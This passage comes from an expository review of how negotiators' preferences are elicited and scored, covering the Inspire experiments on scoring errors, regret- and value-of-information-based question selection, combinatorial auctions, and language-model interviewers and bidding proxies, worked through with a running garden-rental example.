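That ambiguity is a weakness of the circles experiment. A circle with twice the diameter has four times the area, so one agent may think the issue is twice as important and another four times. Perception studies imply that a circle with four times the area looks only about three to three and a half times as large. The case description also included a warning to students that the circles had been drawn casually. An agent's error in points is therefore partly a disagreement about how to read the circles, which is a reason to trust the results about order more.

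### Round numbers and other shortcuts

Some inaccuracy comes from how people choose numbers. In *Representative Decision-Making and the Propensity to Use Round and Sharp Numbers*, Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz studied agents who had to turn bar graphs and text into points. The agents used round numbers more often than precise ones, and those who relied more on round numbers were less accurate. Most agents mixed round and precise numbers, and they were the most accurate.

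Rounding can lose the order of the weights as well as their exact values. If the organiser's agent rounds his weights of 40, 35 and 25 to 40, 40 and 20, the price and the third day look equally important. But the experiment doesn't show that rounding caused most of the errors. Agents who didn't round may have looked at the bars more carefully, and that care could explain why their scores were more accurate. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) also found that Inspire's users relied on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, when preparing their scores.

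How people score the worst option may also cause errors. In a separate exercise, 141 students at four Polish universities rated the sizes of the circles for Mosico's preferences. The researchers judged that 38 had measured each option from the worst one, giving it zero, and that the other 103 had rated the circles in proportion to the largest, leaving the worst option with some points. This matters if the weights are supposed to measure swings, the gains from the worst option to the best. If the owner gives the price a weight of 50 but gives 20 points to the worst price, 900 euros, moving to the best price adds only 30 to her score, so the price counts for less than its weight suggests.

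Motivation could also affect accuracy, since agents who want to compete, please the other side or learn may prepare differently. A statistical model of Inspire users linked their own motives to both errors and poorer preparation. However, another analysis found very weak correlations between accuracy and answers to a standard questionnaire about how people handle conflict. Its only significant finding was that people with a moderate tendency to compromise were more accurate than others. Picking reliable agents by their motives or bargaining style would therefore be hard, and checking their points is more promising.

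### Effects on the talks and the agreement

An agent with the wrong points can misread the other side's moves. In the earlier example, the organiser might change his offer from 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed to 1,200 euros for two days with the garden open. This offer is better for the owner by her own scores, rising from 60 to 80, but it drops from 80 to 72 by her agent's scores, so the agent may respond by taking a harder line.

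The researchers checked this by comparing which moves in each negotiation were concessions under the agent's points and which were concessions under the principal's. In the circles experiment, with the circles measured by area, agents who had at least four of the five orders right interpreted 93% of moves correctly, and those who had two or three right interpreted 83% correctly. In the bars experiment, the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agents in the bars experiment who had two or three orders right also misjudged the value of an offer by about 13% on average.

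Evidence that inaccurate scores lead to worse agreements is weaker. In a first analysis of the circles experiment, which measured the circles by radius, Fado's accurate agents reached deals worth 81.3 points to their principal, and its inaccurate agents reached deals worth 76.5. The inaccurate agents thought their deals were worth 80.8, so they didn't know they had done worse. Mosico's accurate and inaccurate agents did about equally well, but the inaccurate ones thought their deals were worth 77.7 points when they were worth 72.9.

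A later analysis divided Fado's agents from both experiments into three groups by accuracy. The most accurate group got the best results for their principals, but most of the differences between neighbouring groups were not statistically significant. The agents who worked with bars didn't significantly overestimate their deals either.

The effect on agreements may be so modest for several reasons. The result also depends on the other side, and an agent with perfect scores may meet a stubborn opponent. Agents may also take more care over the options they expect to end up with than over unrealistic ones. Finally, the students often settled on the same deals. Out of 240 possible deals, five made up half of all agreements in the circles experiment and almost 60% in the bars experiment. If most pairs settle on a few obvious compromises, differences in their scores are less likely to affect the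 result.

An earlier Inspire experiment suggests that accurate scores matter when people use them. Some agents received their principal's preferences only in words and pictures, while others also received the numbers. Agents who had the numbers and used the system's analytical tools got significantly better deals than agents without the tools. The tools made no difference for agents who had only words and pictures.

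### Do other methods give more accurate scores?

Inaccurate scores matter more if a mediator or program uses them to recommend a deal. One common recommendation is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If both fallbacks score zero, the solution in the rental is 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open, with a product of 70 × 80 = 5,600. The same deal at 1,500 euros comes second, with 90 × 60 = 5,400. If the owner's agent mistakenly gives the price 70 points and the garden 20, as before, the first product falls to 62 × 80 = 4,960 and the second stays the same, so the recommended price rises by 300 euros.

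*The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems* (Wachowicz and Roszkowska, 2018) gives an example in which the principals' true scores pointed to a deal with seven concerts, 14 songs, royalties of 2.5% and a bonus of 200,000 dollars. Their agents' scores pointed to a deal with five concerts, 14 songs, royalties of 2% and a bonus of 150,000 dollars.

The study compared direct rating with a combination of MARS and UTASTAR, a refined version of UTA. The average quality of the recommendations did not differ significantly, but direct rating led to the true Nash solution in more of the negotiations. The researchers simulated the rankings of deals from preferences the agents had already declared, so this is not quite a test of people ranking deals themselves.

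In later tests by Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2022), reported in *Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?*, people did rank deals. A simulation first showed that UTA can produce accurate scores. In an experiment, some negotiators ranked deals that the researchers had chosen, and others chose their own examples. UTA did worse than direct rating unless the researchers supplied the deals.

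This makes sense because some rankings reveal little. If the owner picked three deals that differed only in price, her ranking would contain no information about how she values the garden. Someone who already knew which examples would be informative would probably need less help from UTA.

Wachowicz and Roszkowska then tried an enhanced version that supplied the deals, added some elements of direct rating and let users improve the scores over several rounds. It produced better scores, but users had mixed opinions of it. It may therefore be sensible to combine the two methods, so that a party gives points to the issues and then checks them against some well-chosen deals. Inspire already does something similar. After the direct rating, it shows the user some complete deals with their scores, and if the user changes a score, it recalculates the points. The high error rates in the Inspire experiments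 suggest that offering this check isn't enough to make people use it well.

### From assigned preferences to one's own

The Inspire experiments most closely resemble a negotiation in which a lawyer, an employee or a program works from someone else's instructions, because the students also had to interpret a description and turn it into numbers. Their grades depended partly on how well they negotiated and how carefully they prepared, so they had some reason to take the task seriously, but a professional who could lose a client may be more careful.

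It is less clear how far the error rates apply to the owner scoring her own preferences. She doesn't have to interpret circles and is unlikely to forget that she wants the garden open, so the experiments probably exaggerate how often people make those mistakes when scoring for themselves. But unlike a student's principal, she may still be working out what she wants, so she could follow every instruction and still produce points that don't match what she would choose a week later.

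Mistakes in using the method are more likely to carry over to people scoring their own preferences, because they have little to do with whose preferences are being scored. People scoring their own preferences can also round too much, give an issue a weight without considering its range, or miss that the form lists the issues in a different order.

Nobody has a correct set of points to compare with the owner's, but a mediator can test whether her answers are consistent. Her table scores 1,200 euros for two days with the garden open 20 points higher than 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed. If she says she prefers the second deal, either the points or her answer is wrong.

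Showing the owner several complete rankings and asking which fits best may not reliably reveal her preferences. In laboratory experiments, economics students ranked a set of offers and then judged how useful they found several computer-generated rankings of the same offers. Most often, they rated a ranking that was further from their own as more useful than one that was closer. They may have misunderstood the computer-generated rankings, or their own rankings may not have reflected what they wanted. The mediator would face the same uncertainty with the owner, and would have to ask her why she prefers one deal to another before changing her points.

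## Choosing which questions to ask when each answer costs effort

In direct rating, a party scores every option in advance, including options that will never be part of a deal. Answering takes time and patience, which researchers in automated negotiation call the user's "bother cost". To reduce it, a mediator or program can ask one question at a time and choose each one based on the answers so far.

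The mediator starts with all the scoring functions that the party might have, works out which question would most improve the choice of deal, and asks it. She then drops the scoring functions that the answer contradicts and repeats these steps until no remaining question is worth the trouble of answering. How she values a question depends on whether she treats the remaining scoring functions simply as possible or also assigns them probabilities.

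### What the mediator doesn't know

Suppose the parties have settled on three days, and two deals remain:

- A: 1,500 euros, garden closed
- B: 1,200 euros, garden open

The length is the same in both, so only the price and the garden matter. Let $w$ be the garden's share of their combined weight, which leaves $1 - w$ for the price. The owner still gives 1,200 euros 60% of the points for the best price. On a scale from 0 to 1, her scores are

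$$u(A) = 1 - w, \qquad u(B) = 0.6(1 - w) + w = 0.6 + 0.4w$$

B is better for her when $w$ is more than 2/7, or about 0.29. In the direct rating, she gave the price 50 points and the garden 40, so $w$ is 40/90, or about 0.44. But suppose the mediator hasn't seen those points and knows only that $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

### Limiting the worst case

If the mediator recommends A and $w$ is really 0.6, the owner gets a deal worth 0.4 when she could have had one worth 0.84, for a regret of 0.44. If the mediator recommends B, the worst case is $w = 0.2$, where B is worth 0.68 and A is worth 0.8, for a regret of 0.12. A cautious mediator would therefore recommend B.

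In general, let $U$ be the set of scoring functions that fit the answers so far. The maximum regret of a deal $x$ is

$$MR(x) = \max_{u \in U} \max_{x'} \left[ u(x') - u(x) \right]$$

This is the most the party could lose by accepting $x$ instead of the best alternative $x'$, if its true scoring function is the least favourable one in $U$. The deal with the smallest maximum regret is the minimax-regret choice. The mediator doesn't need probabilities to find it, which is useful with a client she has never met. She can also tell the owner that B scores at most 0.12 below the best alternative. Vente and colleagues suggest that guarantees of this kind could help people trust negotiating programs.

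The mediator can also use maximum regret to choose her questions. Asking which side of 2/7 the weight $w$ is on reduces the maximum regret to zero, whatever the answer. If she instead asks whether $w$ is above 0.4 and the answer is no, B could still be worse than A by 0.12, so the maximum regret is no lower than before.

### Weighing the average gain against the cost

Now suppose the mediator thinks that every value of $w$ from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally likely. The average is 0.4, which gives A an expected score of 0.6 and B an expected score of 0.76. Without asking anything, she would recommend B. If she asked whether $w$ is above or below 2/7, there would be a 3 in 14 chance that she would switch to A, which would raise the owner's score by 0.06 on average. The question is therefore worth 3/14 × 0.06, or about 0.013.

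This is its expected value of information. For a question $q$ with possible answers $r$,

$$EVOI(q) = \sum_r P(r) \max_x E[u(x) \mid r] - \max_x E[u(x)]$$

The first term is the expected score if the mediator hears the answer and then picks the best deal, and the second is the expected score if she picks one now. The question is worth asking if the difference outweighs the effort of getting the answer.

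When $w$ is 0.4, an extra 300 euros adds 0.24 to the owner's score, so 0.013 is worth about 16 euros to her. If answering would be more trouble than that, the mediator should recommend B without asking. But a mediator who worries about the worst case might still ask, because the possible loss of 0.12 is worth about 113 euros to an owner whose weight is 0.2. Both methods lead to B, but they can differ on when to stop asking. The average is the better guide if the mediator has good reason to think the weights are equally likely, but a poor one if the mediator assumed this without evidence.

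The owner would struggle to say whether her garden weight exceeds 2/7, but she can say whether she prefers deal A or deal B, which answers the same question. With only two deals, the mediator can find that question without a formula. The formula becomes useful when there are more deals and the mediator can ask about only a few of the possible comparisons.

It also shows that an informative question can be useless for this choice. Asking whether $w$ is above 0.4 would rule out half of the possible weights. If the answer is yes, B is certainly better. If the answer is no, the average weight is 0.3, and B still has the higher expected score, by 0.72 to 0.70. The mediator would therefore recommend B either way.

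### Negotiation between computing systems

In some systems, programs answer the questions, and the effort is computation. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) describes a data centre in which one program divides computing capacity among several workload managers. Each manager is a program that serves clients whose contracts pay for fast responses. Calculating the revenue from even one level of capacity can take a great deal of computation, so the central program can't request a manager's whole scoring function.

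Instead, the central program asks each manager for its expected revenue at a few levels of capacity. More capacity never reduces revenue, so these answers limit what the manager could earn at the levels in between. If it would earn 10 with 30% of the capacity and 50 with 60%, it would earn between 10 and 50 with 45%. From these limits, the program finds the division of capacity with the smallest maximum regret, and the rival division that could turn out better by that amount. It then takes each manager's share under one of these two divisions and asks about the level midway between the known levels on either side of that share. The answer may show that the first division is better than it looked, or that the rival is worse.

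The researchers tested this method with three and four managers against asking at random and splitting every gap in half. Their method reduced regret much faster, apparently exponentially, but they show typical runs rather than averages over many runs. Regret fell more slowly with four managers than with three, and with more than four the computation became prohibitive after about 15 questions each.

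They also prove that questions of this kind sometimes can't make regret small. If a manager's revenue jumps at an unknown level of capacity, regret may stay at half of the largest manager's possible revenue or more, however many questions the central program asks. The owner's preferences over price could have a similar jump. If she needs 1,137 euros for a roof repair, her scores for 1,100 and 1,200 euros won't show where the jump is. If the parties can only choose from a short list of prices, she can score each one and the problem doesn't arise.

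The managers all belong to one company and share its aim of maximising total revenue, so they have no reason to mislead the central program, and adding up their scores is reasonable. Neither point would hold for the owner and the organiser.

### Questions an auctioneer can skip

A combinatorial auction can involve even more possible questions. People bid on bundles of items, because two items together may be worth more or less to them than the sum of their separate values. With ten items there are 1,023 possible bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently.

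In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm (2002) tested how many of these values an auctioneer needs in order to find the allocation with the highest total value and prove that no other allocation has a higher one. They assumed that an extra item never makes a bundle worse, since the bidder can throw it away, so one answer can limit many other values. If a bidder values all ten items together at 100, no smaller bundle can be worth more than 100 to her.

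With two bidders and ten items, the auctioneer would need 2,046 answers to learn both bidders' values for every bundle. Choosing questions at random and skipping those with known answers saved very little. But when the auctioneer asked only about bundles that the bidder might still win, the average fell to 361 questions, about 17% of the total. This share fell further as the number of items grew.

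Sometimes the best question is about a bundle the bidder can no longer win. Suppose she could still win either of two small bundles, and both are part of a larger bundle that she can no longer win. If she values the larger bundle at 40, neither small one can be worth more than 40 to her, and that may rule out both at once. Hudson and Sandholm prove that asking only about winnable bundles at most doubles the expected number of questions.

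An earlier method asked about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations. Depending on how it broke ties, it needed either all of the answers or about half of them. A question's usefulness depended on how much the answer would narrow down the possible values, not on how many allocations it would affect.

Hudson and Sandholm also let bidders give easier answers. Also asking which of two bundles a bidder preferred reduced the total effort from 361 to 324, assuming a comparison took a tenth of the effort of giving an exact value. In another version, bidders gave rough limits on a value and refined them only when necessary. With two bidders and eight items, this took 230 units of effort, compared with 1,020 for working out every value exactly, and adding comparisons reduced it to 172. These savings depend on assumptions about effort, and nobody measured how hard real bidders found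 the questions.

Each result is an average over ten sets of randomly generated values, so it may not hold in real auctions. Even with the better methods, a human bidder would have to answer about 180 questions. But in any negotiation, once one party has ruled out a deal, the mediator usually has no reason to ask the others what they think of it.

### Asking during the bargaining

A negotiating agent may not know which deals the other side would accept, but it can estimate how likely each one is to be accepted. In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) use such estimates to decide when the agent should ask its user a question. In their model, each question takes effort to answer and reveals the user's exact score for one deal, and the agent may only propose or accept deals it has asked about.

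They solve this with a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about opening boxes. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open, and the player keeps only the best prize found. Weitzman showed that each box can be given an index $z$, which solves

$$\int_z^\infty (x - z) \, dF(x) = c$$

where $c$ is the cost of opening the box and $F$ is the probability distribution of the prize $x$. A player who already had a prize worth $z$ would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest index first and stop when the best prize so far is worth more than every remaining index. For the negotiating agent, the boxes are deals, and a prize is what proposing the deal is worth after allowing for the chance of refusal.

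In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is near the end of a negotiation to buy software. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2 to the agent, and each question lowers its payoff by 0.2.

| Deal | User's possible scores | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | certain | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | certain | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The first two deals have the same average score, but the agent should ask about deal 1 first because it might be excellent. If its score is above 0.325, the agent should accept it. Otherwise it should ask about deal 3 and propose that one.

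However, this strategy is best only because the agent must ask before proposing a deal. In the example, proposing deal 3 without asking would be worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.525 on average, while the recommended strategy is worth about 0.35 after subtracting the effort of answering questions. Baarslag and Gerding require the agent to ask first because an unfamiliar deal might be worse than no deal, but deal 3 can't be, since its lowest possible score is 0.8. The method therefore suits a user who insists on approving each deal before her agent proposes it.

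In 200 simulated negotiations with ten possible deals each, all repeated ten times, the method did significantly better than asking at random, asking about everything, or asking about the deals with the highest expected value. It came close to the results of an agent that knew in advance what the other side would accept. When each question cost more than about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and break off the talks. The simulation drew users' true scores from the same distributions that the agent used as its beliefs, so it doesn't show how the method performs when those beliefs are wrong.

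### Asking only when the answer would change the offers

In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017), the agent can propose deals it hasn't asked about, but it can ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a deal's score is above 0.7. It plans a series of offers from the highest expected score to the lowest and works out how much each possible answer would improve the plan.

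This makes some questions less valuable than they would be if the user could choose the deal herself. Suppose the owner's agent has time to propose both A and B, and failing to reach an agreement is worth zero. If the organiser would accept only one of them, the owner gets that one whichever her agent proposes first. The order matters only if he would accept both. If he accepts each with a probability of 0.5, independently of the other, learning whether her weight is above or below 2/7 is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.003.

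Baarslag and Kaisers tested the method in three small scenarios from a 2012 competition between negotiating agents: a laptop purchase, a flight booking and a case in which one side's gain was the other's loss. The agent had ten rounds to make offers. It started with no information about how the user scored any deal, but it had the probability that the other side would accept each one. The researchers compared it with agents that asked whichever question would split the remaining possibilities most evenly. Choosing questions by their effect on the negotiation gave significantly better results at every level of effort per answer tested.

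The agent also did significantly better than one that asked nothing, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the highest possible score. This limit is far below the 0.65 in the earlier study, probably because a yes-or-no answer gives less information than an exact score and this agent could make an offer without asking first.

The method looks only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions would take too much computation. This can make it stop too soon. If two facts together would change the owner's choice but neither would on its own, the agent may ask about neither.

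Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, describe an agent that calculates the best deal to ask about and the best cut-off for it, whereas Baarslag and Kaisers's agent chose cut-offs from a fixed list (0.1, 0.2 and so on). They prove that a question has no value if neither answer would change the deal's place in the planned order of offers. Their earlier FastVOI algorithm achieved the same results as Baarslag and Kaisers's method with less computation, which matters when the agent has only seconds to decide.

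A person may still find these questions strange. Asking whether B scores above 0.7 is the same as asking whether the owner would prefer B for certain to a gamble with a 70% chance of her best deal and a 30% chance of her worst. A cautious owner might choose B just to avoid the gamble, and the agent would then overestimate how much she likes having the garden open.

### Questions and rankings before the talks

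An agent that can't interrupt its user during a negotiation has to learn the user's preferences beforehand. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2023), in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, propose doing this by asking the user for a short series of comparisons. They assume additive scoring and initially treat every set of weights as equally likely.

The organiser would first compare 900 euros for two days with 1,500 euros for three days, with the garden closed in both. He prefers the first deal because price has a weight of 40 and length has a weight of 35. The next question opens the garden in the deal he rejected, and he now prefers that deal by 60 points to 40. Each answer rules out exactly half of the remaining sets of weights, so two questions leave a quarter of them. With $n$ issues, the method can halve the remaining sets in this way for the first $n - 1$ questions.

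No other method can guarantee a greater reduction in the worst case. Magra and colleagues compared this guarantee with random questions of the same type, excluding those whose answers were already known. In simulations with three to eight issues, the random questions left at least as much uncertainty as the guarantee allows in 74% to 90% of cases. But halving the possible weights doesn't necessarily improve the choice of deal, as the question about 0.4 showed. The method makes more sense before the talks, when the agent may not know which deals are realistic.

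Other agents have to work from what their users have already told them. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is a regular contest between negotiating programs from different research groups. In the 2019 contest, agents received a ranking of some of the possible deals instead of their users' scoring functions, and had to work out the rest of the users' preferences.

*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) presents an agent for this situation, called ANESIA. Before the talks, it searches for the weights and option scores that best reproduce the ranking. It searches with the firefly algorithm, which tries many candidate scoring functions at once and moves the weaker ones towards the better ones. It measures how well each candidate fits by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical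 and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In eight scenarios with two users each, the agent received a correct ranking of either 5% or 10% of the possible deals. With 5%, it put 63% to 85% of deals in the right order, 72% on average. With 10%, the average rose to 80%, but the estimated points became less accurate in 13 of the 16 cases. This may be because the search is designed only to match the order, and many sets of points can produce the same order.

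Ranking 5% of the deals can also take a lot of work. The user would have had to rank about 780 deals in the largest scenario, which had 15,625, but only two or three in the smallest, which had 48.

Bagga and colleagues then ran a tournament of 23,040 negotiations in which ANESIA and eight agents from the 2017 to 2019 contests all faced one another. ANESIA took part in 5,120 of them and reached a deal in only 51%. Its user's average score was 0.95 when it reached a deal, the highest of any agent, but 0.66 when failures were counted, compared with 0.76 for the best agent. That agent knew its user's true scores, but another that, like ANESIA, had only a partial ranking averaged 0.74. Bagga and colleagues attribute the failures to ANESIA's high demands, so these results are weak evidence on whether a better model of the user leads to better deals.

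Researchers have also tried other ways to fill in the missing scores. *Automated Negotiations Under User Preference Uncertainty* (Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, 2019) uses linear programming, as UTA does, and reports that its model became accurate with very little information in a simulated energy-sharing scheme. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can estimate a deal's unknown score from the scores of similar deals and indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

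### When users make mistakes

In most of these tests, a simulated user answers every question correctly, using a scoring function of the kind the agent assumes. Real users can make mistakes, and a method that treats every answer as correct can't recover from them. Suppose the owner misreads the two deals and says that she prefers A. The mediator concludes that $w$ is below 2/7 and recommends A with a maximum regret of zero. In fact $w$ is 0.44, and the owner's regret is 0.22. Later questions will concern only weights between 0.2 and 2/7, so they can't reveal the error.

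In *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015), Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini criticise several minimax-regret methods for being unable to handle contradictory answers. Their system, CLEO, has users compare pairs of options and looks for a scoring function that fits the answers well without having to match all of them. They report that it recovered from poor early choices in tests that included inaccurate answers.

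Methods that use probabilities can also allow for mistakes, but this changes which questions are worth asking. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever her weight is. If she says she prefers A, the probability that $w$ is below 2/7 rises from 21% to 71%. But B still has the higher expected score, because wrongly recommending A lowers the score by much more on average than wrongly recommending B. The mediator would recommend B whatever the owner said, so a question that was worth 0.013 with perfect answers is now worth nothing. This happens with any error rate above about 7%. In practice the question may be worth more than this, since people are more likely to answer wrongly when two deals are nearly equal and a mistake has little effect on the score.

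An agent can also go wrong even when every answer is correct. If the organiser wants the third day only when the garden is open, no additive scoring function fits his preferences. An agent that assumes one may still find weights that match his few answers, and then confidently misjudge the deals it hasn't asked about.

The burden of being asked is just as uncertain. The negotiation studies assume a value for it, usually the same for every question, although their formulas allow it to vary. A tenth question may annoy the owner more than the first, and asking her to put a price on something sacred could be a far greater burden than the few seconds it takes to answer. Baarslag and Kaisers leave measuring these burdens to future work.

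All of these methods also choose among questions about issues and options that someone has already listed. Learning about the owner's roses would take an open-ended question, because no comparison between an open and a closed garden would have prompted her to mention them.

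## Eliciting preferences in conversation with a language model

A mediator could put the list of issues aside and ask the owner what would make the weekend go well for her. Suppose she answers that she is looking forward to the new flower beds, as long as somebody waters them in August, when she is away. Nobody had listed watering, so the mediator can now add it as an issue with two options: the organiser's group comes back to water the beds, or it doesn't.

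Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, can now ask thousands of people at once the kind of open questions that good interviewers ask. Using the answers is harder, because a search for a deal needs a ranking of possible deals and the answers are sentences. Some designs have the language model work out what those sentences imply for each deal. Others use the language model only to read and write, and keep the estimates of the party's preferences in a separate statistical model.

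### Interviews and invented test cases

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI, question people for five minutes. The same model then read the transcript and estimated how likely each person was to say yes in cases it hadn't asked about. They tried three kinds of question, which might look like this in the rental:

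| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Open-ended | What worries you about having a group in your garden? |
| Yes-or-no | Would you allow planting if the group stayed away from the roses? |
| Invented test case | Twelve people want to plant two beds by the terrace and would pay 1,200 euros for two days. Would you accept? |

An open question lets the owner bring up anything, but she has to do most of the work. A test case is easier to answer and may describe a situation she hadn't thought of, but her answer covers only that situation.

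The 388 participants decided which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. Judged by how much and how quickly the predictions improved, the interviews beat the paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, though the difference was not statistically significant for the bread question. Participants generally found the interviews less demanding than writing.

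For email addresses, the predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants had also stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. The owner could similarly say "no digging" and then approve a plan that involves digging, because she was thinking of the roses when she said it.

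GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study is still useful because it tested interviews on real people, while most later work has used simulated users. Li and colleagues also tried simulated users, and found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on the morality of stealing bread.

### Proxies that answer for a bidder

In the combinatorial auctions described earlier, where people bid on bundles of items, each bidder had to answer about 180 questions even when the questions were carefully chosen. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a proxy, a program that deals with the auctioneer on her behalf and asks her questions when necessary.

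They started from an older design without a language model. Each bidder's proxy keeps a provisional list of bundles and their values. The auctioneer works out an allocation and prices from all the proxies' lists, and each proxy asks its bidder whether she is content with her bundle at that price. If she would rather have another bundle, the proxy asks what it is worth to her. It then takes out one item at a time and asks again, leaving out every item whose removal doesn't lower the value. The proxy adds the resulting bundle to its list, and the auctioneer recalculates the allocation and prices.

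Replacing this procedure with a language model that chose among the same kinds of question barely reduced the number of exchanges. Both versions needed about ten with each bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible total value. A version that also estimated the values of bundles the bidder hadn't mentioned needed four, and adding one open question at the start cut this to two. Most of the reduction therefore came from estimating what a person with these tastes would pay, and the open question improved those estimates. The proxies bid only 75% of each estimated value, since an overestimate could leave the bidder paying more than a bundle was worth to her.

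The guesses may stay inexact as the auction goes on, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid. It begins with the open question and the guesses, then switches to the older procedure after ten rounds and reduces the guessed values by 5% in each later round. The hybrid improved quickly at first and eventually reached the best allocation, but it needed about ten more exchanges than the older procedure to learn a bidder's values exactly.

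These auctions were small, with six items and three bidders each, and every bidder was simulated. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the bidders' descriptions, answered for them and ran the proxies, which should make the proxies unusually good at guessing the bidders' preferences. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google model inferred similar values from the same descriptions. This shows that the descriptions are clear, but not that real buyers are like the simulated ones.

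A proxy can also work without asking the person further questions. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies business schools that assign students to courses with limited places. Students normally enter a value for each course on a form and can mark pairs that go well or badly together, but they often make mistakes. In the paper's design, a student instead writes one paragraph about what she wants. A language model uses it to answer a long series of questions about which of two timetables she would prefer, and a second program learns her scoring function from those answers.

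The paragraph can include conditions that are impossible to express by giving each course its own points. For example, she might want two courses only if she can take them together, just as the organiser might want the third day only if the garden is open.

The language model sometimes gives wrong answers, although it was right more than 71% of the time in the tests. Soumalias and colleagues prove that as long as the model is right more than half the time, the student's true scoring function still fits the answers best, by the measure their program uses. This helps with scattered errors, but omissions are worse. If the student forgets to mention that she works on Fridays, the model may get every comparison involving Fridays wrong in the same direction, and asking it more questions won't help.

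In the simulation, one paragraph raised the value of a student's timetable by 19.3% over what she would have got from the form alone, compared with 14.2% when she answered 20 comparisons herself. The simulated students made mistakes on the form that matched those of real students in an earlier laboratory study. But a language model with access to their exact values wrote the paragraphs, so these students knew what they wanted and forgot little. The researchers also removed the limits on course places. Even so, the rank correlation between the learned rankings and the true ones rose only from 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match.

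### Keeping the estimates in a separate model

A language model that reads a transcript and names the best deal doesn't give a measure of uncertainty, and it may interpret the same words differently at different points in the conversation. Hybrid designs try to avoid these problems by combining a language model with the statistical methods of the previous section. An early example was PEBOL, which *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes as using Bayesian optimisation to guide a language model's questions.

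*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) is a more elaborate hybrid that recommends investment portfolios. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights on the user's goals and a probability for each set. It first asks what matters to the user, then asks her to compare two portfolios or two goals, or to confirm a rule such as "nothing above this level of risk". When she writes freely, a language model scores how strongly her words bear on each goal, and the system raises the probability of the weights that agree with them. Typed and chosen answers therefore update the same estimates. If a rule is absolute, the system discards any portfolio that breaks it, so it could handle a party that refuses certain trades whatever it is offered in return.

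The system can also add a goal partway through the conversation. Suppose the owner's raw weights are 50 for the price, 40 for the garden and 10 for the length, and the system adds watering with a weight of 25. The total is now 125. Scaled back to 100, the weights become 40, 32, 8 and 20. The first three keep their proportions, so her ranking of deals that differ only on those three issues doesn't change.

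However, GUIDE accepts a new goal only if it can express it through features the options already have, such as a portfolio's fees or volatility. None of the twelve rental deals has a feature for watering, so a program built this way could interpret the owner's sentence correctly and still reject the new goal until someone added watering to the deals.

To choose a question, GUIDE works out how much each one would reduce its uncertainty about the user's ranking of the options. It measures this uncertainty by entropy,

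$$H = -\sum_\sigma P(\sigma) \log P(\sigma)$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the possible rankings. A system that relied on entropy alone might ask the useless question from the earlier example, whether the garden's weight is above 0.4, because the answer would reduce the entropy from 0.75 to 0.49 bits on average.

In tests with simulated investors, GUIDE's early recommendations were closer to the best available portfolio than those of two earlier systems, including PEBOL, and those of language models working alone. Tiwari and colleagues also report that mixing several kinds of question made the estimates less stable late in the conversation.

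*BED-LLM* (2025) reports similar gains from choosing questions by how much information they are expected to provide. Simulated users received better film recommendations with this method than when a language model questioned them under a plain instruction, and the advantage was clearest when the questioner and the user were different kinds of model. One explanation is that a model questioning a copy of itself guesses well even without the method. If so, studies that use one model for both roles, like the auction experiment, may be weak evidence of how well it would question a person.

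### Learning from what the other side says

An agent can use the same statistics on the other party's remarks, which it hears whether or not it asks anything. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, start with a list of hypotheses about the other side's weights and option scores. They update the probability of each hypothesis $h$ after an offer $d$ and a remark $z$:

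$$P(h \mid d, z) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(z \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A language model reduces each remark to a target and a stance, such as "garden" and "prefer". The method assumes that the more a party cares about an issue, the more likely it is to speak up for it. If the garden has 40% of the total weight, the probability of a remark in favour of the garden is 0.4. For offers, the method assumes that the other party starts by demanding a lot and gradually lowers the score it aims for. An offer therefore supports the hypotheses under which the offer's score is close to the one the party is currently aiming for.

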